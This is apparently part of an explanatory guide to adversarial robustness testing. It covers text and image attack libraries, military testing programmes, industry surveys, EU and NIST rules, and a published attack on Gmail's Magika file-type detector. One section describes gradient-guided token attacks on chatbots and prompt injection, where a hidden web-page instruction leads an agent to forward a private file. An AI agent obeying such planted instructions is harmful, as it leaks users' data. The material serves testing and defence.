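TextAttack can test text classifiers, which ART's image attacks can't do. It looks for words that affect a classifier's answer, replaces them with synonyms or misspellings, and checks that the new sentence still resembles the old one. For example, it might change "dull" to "muted" in a film review's description of the plot, and a sentiment classifier might then label the review positive.

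URET is a closer fit for malware or domain names, where the tester has to change the object itself, but its last commit was in 2024.

### Chatbots and agents

PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* says that the library supports "all data types" and lists images, tables, audio and video, but not text. Most of ART's attacks are poorly suited to chatbots.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. An attack can change a pixel slightly, but it can change a word only by turning it into a different word. Suppose "stop" is (0.20, 0.90) and "go" is (0.80, 0.10). An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 can change each number by up to 0.05, so it can move "stop" to (0.25, 0.85). No word has those numbers, and the nearest one is still "stop". The attack needs a budget of 0.80 to reach "go".

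Counting changed words doesn't give a sensible perturbation budget either, because deleting "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. Someone attacking a chatbot also usually has no original message to stay close to, and can write anything over as many turns as the service allows.

Gradients can still guide a search through text. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a request and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million ways to replace one of the 20. A single backward pass roughly ranks them all, and the attacker then tries the most promising ones. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the result is often gibberish that a filter can detect.

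Scoring is harder too, because a chatbot's reply has no single correct label. A person or a second model has to judge whether the reply is harmful, and both make mistakes. Replies also vary between attempts, so the tester has to send each prompt many times, as when testing a randomised defence.

An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, and the damage comes from its actions. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page might forward a private file. To test for this, a tester has to give the agent realistic tools and fake data, plant the instruction, and check the logs for the forwarded file. NIST (2026) says its new draft catalogue of attacks focuses on agentic systems and has a separate index for them.

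Several tools are built for this work:

- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, automates attack conversations. It can rewrite a request in different forms, send it over several turns and score the replies.
- **garak**, from NVIDIA, works more like a vulnerability scanner. It sends large sets of known attack prompts and runs detectors on the answers.
- **ARES**, the AI Robustness Evaluation System, is IBM's own newer framework. The tester chooses a goal for the attack, a strategy for pursuing it and a way to evaluate the replies. It has no connection with ARES 2.0, an academic tool for image models in Owotogbe and colleagues' study.

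None of these three is among the study's 28 tools, probably because the study took its search terms from 11 older libraries. The 3.4-year median may therefore not apply to these three.

ART's methods remain useful for parts of a chatbot that take numerical input. If the chatbot accepts photographs, the gradient-based attacks used on a road-sign classifier also apply. The tester can set a perturbation budget for the picture, but still needs a way to judge the reply.

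## Who tests models this way, who requires it, and does it match real attacks?

The best-documented users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are US defence agencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the library's development through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. The Pentagon's AI office later paid IBM to adapt the library for military testing.

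### From GARD to HEART

DARPA started GARD because existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simplistic measures that might have little to do with security, according to the programme's page, *GARD*. GARD therefore tested defences in scenarios. For a road-sign classifier, a scenario might specify the camera's position, the signs in view and the part of each sign that an attacker can cover.

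GARD's researchers built a test bed called Armory, where a tester can run these scenarios, alter them and repeat the evaluation. Armory relies heavily on ART for its attacks and model wrappers. ART started outside GARD, as a way for academics to share their methods. DARPA (2021) reported that GARD was adding datasets and evaluation procedures to make ART a standard tool.

In December 2021, DARPA announced the public release of Armory, along with APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors, and a set of "test dummies" from Google Research. The dummies are defences that experts already know to be broken, so if a tester measures high robust accuracy on one, the attack must be at fault. This makes them good practice for spotting inflated results.

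Armory-library, an ordinary Python package, has since replaced the GARD version. DARPA and the US Army funded the package, but its sample notebook uses a civilian task, running projected gradient descent against a classifier of food photographs.

IBM adapted ART into the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit (HEART). HEART is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a family of testing tools run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a presentation on the project, lists drones and surveillance as intended uses.

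HEART contains a selection of ART's methods. The HEART documentation classifies attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they need access to the model's internals. IBM divides HEART into modules for estimators, attacks and metrics, and a typical test uses them in that order, as in ART. HEART's wrappers follow MAITE, a set of common interfaces that lets JATIC's tools work together.

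HEART also keeps metadata about each assessment, for quality assurance, and has a graphical application for testers who write little code.

HEART's public examples mostly measure accuracy on clean and attacked images, and one also compares running times on different hardware. They teach people to use the software, and none assesses a military system. The Pentagon paid for this kind of testing, but no release decision based on a HEART test appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result has ever kept a model out of service.

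### What companies report

Evidence from private companies comes from interviews and surveys. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is an early Microsoft study based on interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives this result as 25 out of 28, which doesn't match its table.

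Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. When Kumar's team asked which attack would hurt them most, poisoning came first with ten votes, and adversarial examples got two. Nobody chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because the organisations had no products such as cars or drones. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails.

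Many analysts also wrongly assumed that the algorithms in TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against such attacks, when ordinarily trained networks have near-zero robust accuracy.

Three years later, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) examined why companies still had so few defences. Mink's team interviewed 21 people and found that a key obstacle was lack of exposure to the subject and its tools, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

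Larger surveys give a better picture of what attackers could do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that organisations put more defences in place if they had met threats or expected to become a target. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), they asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders have to their models and data. They report that companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or give them no access.

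That result supports black-box testing for some systems, but the 2023 survey also found that researchers studying black-box evasion assume more queries than real services are likely to allow. Some attacks need few queries, so Grosse and colleagues don't conclude that such systems are safe. They surveyed unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the exact proportions may not hold for industry as a whole.

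*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on interviews with 15 people, reports that some participants couldn't assure their clients that their AI was secure because their own vendors had given them no such assurance. Only three said that existing security measures could support technical robustness in at least part of their AI. A company that buys its AI could run a black-box test on the vendor's service if the contract permits it.

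In the newest and smallest study, Kakkad's team surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom it recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. In a sample this small, a few different answers could have changed that result, but it is consistent with the older interviews, in which the people building the models often knew little about attacks on them.

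These studies mostly cover awareness, access and experience of attacks, so they are a poor guide to how many companies attack their own models before release. They also don't show how many use ART to do it.

### Binding duties and guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, in the text published in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, measures against evasion attacks that use adversarial examples. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems before putting them on the market, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. Neither article sets a minimum robust accuracy, a norm or a perturbation budget.

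Developers don't have to meet these requirements yet, because the EU's Council and Parliament postponed them in May 2026 by adopting an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

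The loan model from an earlier section would have to comply in 2027, because the European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The road-sign classifier would be a safety component if it controlled a car's brakes, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws.

Technical standards could turn "appropriate" into something a tester can measure. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. But the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its work. The standards for robustness and cybersecurity are still in development. For now, each developer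 has to choose its own pass mark and be ready to justify it.

A standard will also need a reliable way to test. Cinà and colleagues warn that flawed testing tools could invalidate any certification based on them. If a standard specified only an attack and a number of steps, a model with masked gradients could pass. Talluri describes a feature of Auto-ART that maps its results to the AI Act and other frameworks. This may help with compliance paperwork, but a tester still has to show that the attacks were strong enough.

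In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its attack catalogues as guidance. Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition in March 2025. It classifies attacks and defences and defines terms, so that people who write standards and practice guides can use the same language. Hamin and four co-authors released a draft of its successor on 9 November 2026. The draft has the same purpose but uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI".

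| Document | Legal force | Status | Minimum robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| EU standards on robustness | Voluntary, but compliance brings a legal presumption | In development | Not yet known |
| NIST's 2025 catalogue | Guidance | Published | None |
| NIST's 2026 draft | Guidance | Open for comment until 18 December 2026 | None |

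### The argument that real attackers don't use gradients

Even a well-designed test can waste money if attackers don't use the methods it tests. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a team from universities and industry, argue that security staff haven't prioritised defences against adversarial examples because real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

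Apruzzese and colleagues then looked at a cybersecurity company's deployed phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector's deep-learning model was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, so the company's experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes this case differently from the earlier work, reporting that more than 9,000 pages "evaded" the detector. That figure shouldn't be read as the number of successful evasions, because an uncertain result that sends a page to a human expert isn't a missed attack. The sample still shows that attackers can cause trouble for a deployed model without using any mathematics.

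Another case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. An attacker has to get past all of them. The early layers block large-scale activity, including the repeated queries that a black-box attack needs. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. It also delays its response and combines information from several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference.

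The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Ranking by queries put the third-placed team behind, but its attack may have been the better one if time matters to a criminal.

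Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many of these threats don't justify the cost and lost accuracy of a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or a measure outside the model works better, though it accepts that some organisations need robust models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers of network intrusion detectors have no access to the models' gradients, can't freely query the detectors, and have to respect tight dependencies between features.

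Reported success rates may also exaggerate the danger to online services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds the attacks less effective against real cloud services. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks' efficiency.

All this is good evidence that simple attacks are more common, but it can't show that nobody uses gradients. An altered file doesn't reveal how the attacker found the alteration, and a victim may never notice a successful evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their slides, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

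### Evasion outside the laboratory

Real evasion is well documented if the term includes simple disguises. The phishing pages are one example. Another is the obfuscation in some of the malicious Python packages that Montaruli and colleagues collected. In the 2023 paper by Grosse and colleagues, practitioners also reported evasion attacks on their own systems, but nobody knows how many deployed systems are exposed to them.

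None of this measures how often deployed systems are attacked. Talluri points out that the research lacks field studies that follow these systems and record attacks as they happen. Without such studies, a team that has to estimate the chance of an attack, as the road-sign team did in its release decision, is largely guessing.

### An attack on Gmail's malware checks

The usual reply to these objections is that worst-case tests expose weaknesses that attacks requiring less effort can exploit too. Square Attack's results support this. The attack uses no gradients, yet it often fooled one undefended ImageNet network with its first query. A gradient-based test would have revealed this weakness, which an attacker could have exploited with almost no effort.

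Using gradients can also be the easier way to attack a model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Gmail, which checks attachments in stages. A fast scanner first looks for signs of known malware. File-type detectors, including a neural network called Magika, then identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that checks for the wrong things.

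An attacker therefore doesn't have to fool the specialised malware scanner, only the model that chooses it. Magika reads 512 bytes from the start, middle and end of a file, or 1,536 in total. Nasr's team adapted an attack on language models:

1. For each byte the attack may change, it uses the gradient to list the most promising replacements.
2. It makes a batch of copies of the file, each with one randomly chosen replacement from these lists.
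3. It runs Magika on the copies, keeps the one that comes closest to the desired mistake, and repeats the process.

Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. Malware that fools Magika may still not reach a Gmail user, because it also has to get past the signature scanner and any other file-type detectors. Nasr and colleagues showed that some of their files could evade the whole system. This was a security test rather than a criminal incident, since they had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves.

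The attack was white-box, which was realistic in this case because Google had published Magika as open-source software and Gmail was using the same parameters. A company that releases its model, or builds a product on someone else's public model, can't assume that attackers lack access to the model's gradients.

In response to the test, Nasr's team developed a version of Magika that relies partly on keeping a small amount of information secret, and Google deployed it in Gmail. Against this version, an attacker with plenty of resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This figure measures how much harder the attack has become, but it isn't a safe limit, because a malware author can change far more than 50 bytes if the program still works.

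Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to attack a deployed system. They attribute this to the fact that an adversarial attack is rarely the easiest way to get what the attacker wants. In Gmail's case, however, they argue that such an attack was easier than the usual approach of hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner.

### When gradients become the cheaper option

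The disagreement is therefore largely about cost, which researchers studying attacks rarely measure properly. Apruzzese's team examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave the cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

An invented example shows why working time matters. Suppose a criminal can disguise a malicious file by hand in an hour, with a 30% chance of success. Each success then takes about 3.3 hours on average. Writing a gradient-based attack takes 40 hours, but after that each attempt takes five minutes and works 90% of the time, or about 0.09 hours per success. The number of successes n at which both methods take the same time is

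n = 40 / (3.33 − 0.09) ≈ 12.3

Writing the program makes sense for someone who needs 13 or more files, but a single file is better made by hand. If a coding agent cuts the 40 hours to 4, the program is worthwhile for just two files. Few criminals had such help in 2021 and 2022, so the evidence from those years may understate how attractive these attacks are now.

A tester can apply the same reasoning to a threat model. Gradient-based attacks deserve more attention when the model is public, when one successful method works on many inputs, or when a single error is very valuable to an attacker. If the model sits behind several other checks and each attack needs new manual work, the team may learn more from the tricks its security staff already see.

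### Robustness to several kinds of attack

An accurate white-box test covers weaker attacks within the same limit on perturbation size. If no change of up to 8 colour steps makes the model misread a sign, no random change of that size will either. But an attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit and could tilt the sign, change its colour or cover a corner. Training against small pixel changes may do little to protect against these attacks.

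Talluri reports that MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for 180 attack settings per model. Under the worst of these settings, the models did worse than random guessing, even though their average results had improved.

A model can do worse than chance because the attacker chooses inputs that it gets wrong. On a balanced test with ten classes, random guessing would score about 10% however the pictures were changed, but a classifier's answers depend on the pictures, so an attacker who changes them can make it wrong every time.

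The result depends on how strong the strongest attacks are. Any classifier fails if an attacker can replace the whole picture, so a low worst-case score at an extreme setting may reveal little about realistic attacks. Still, the gap between average and worst-case results is a reason not to rely on the average.

The road-sign team could use this finding without running all 180 settings. It could list the changes someone could plausibly make to a sign, such as tilting, fading, stickers and small pixel changes, and set a realistic limit for each. It should then report robust accuracy for each type of change, along with the share of signs the model reads correctly under all of them.
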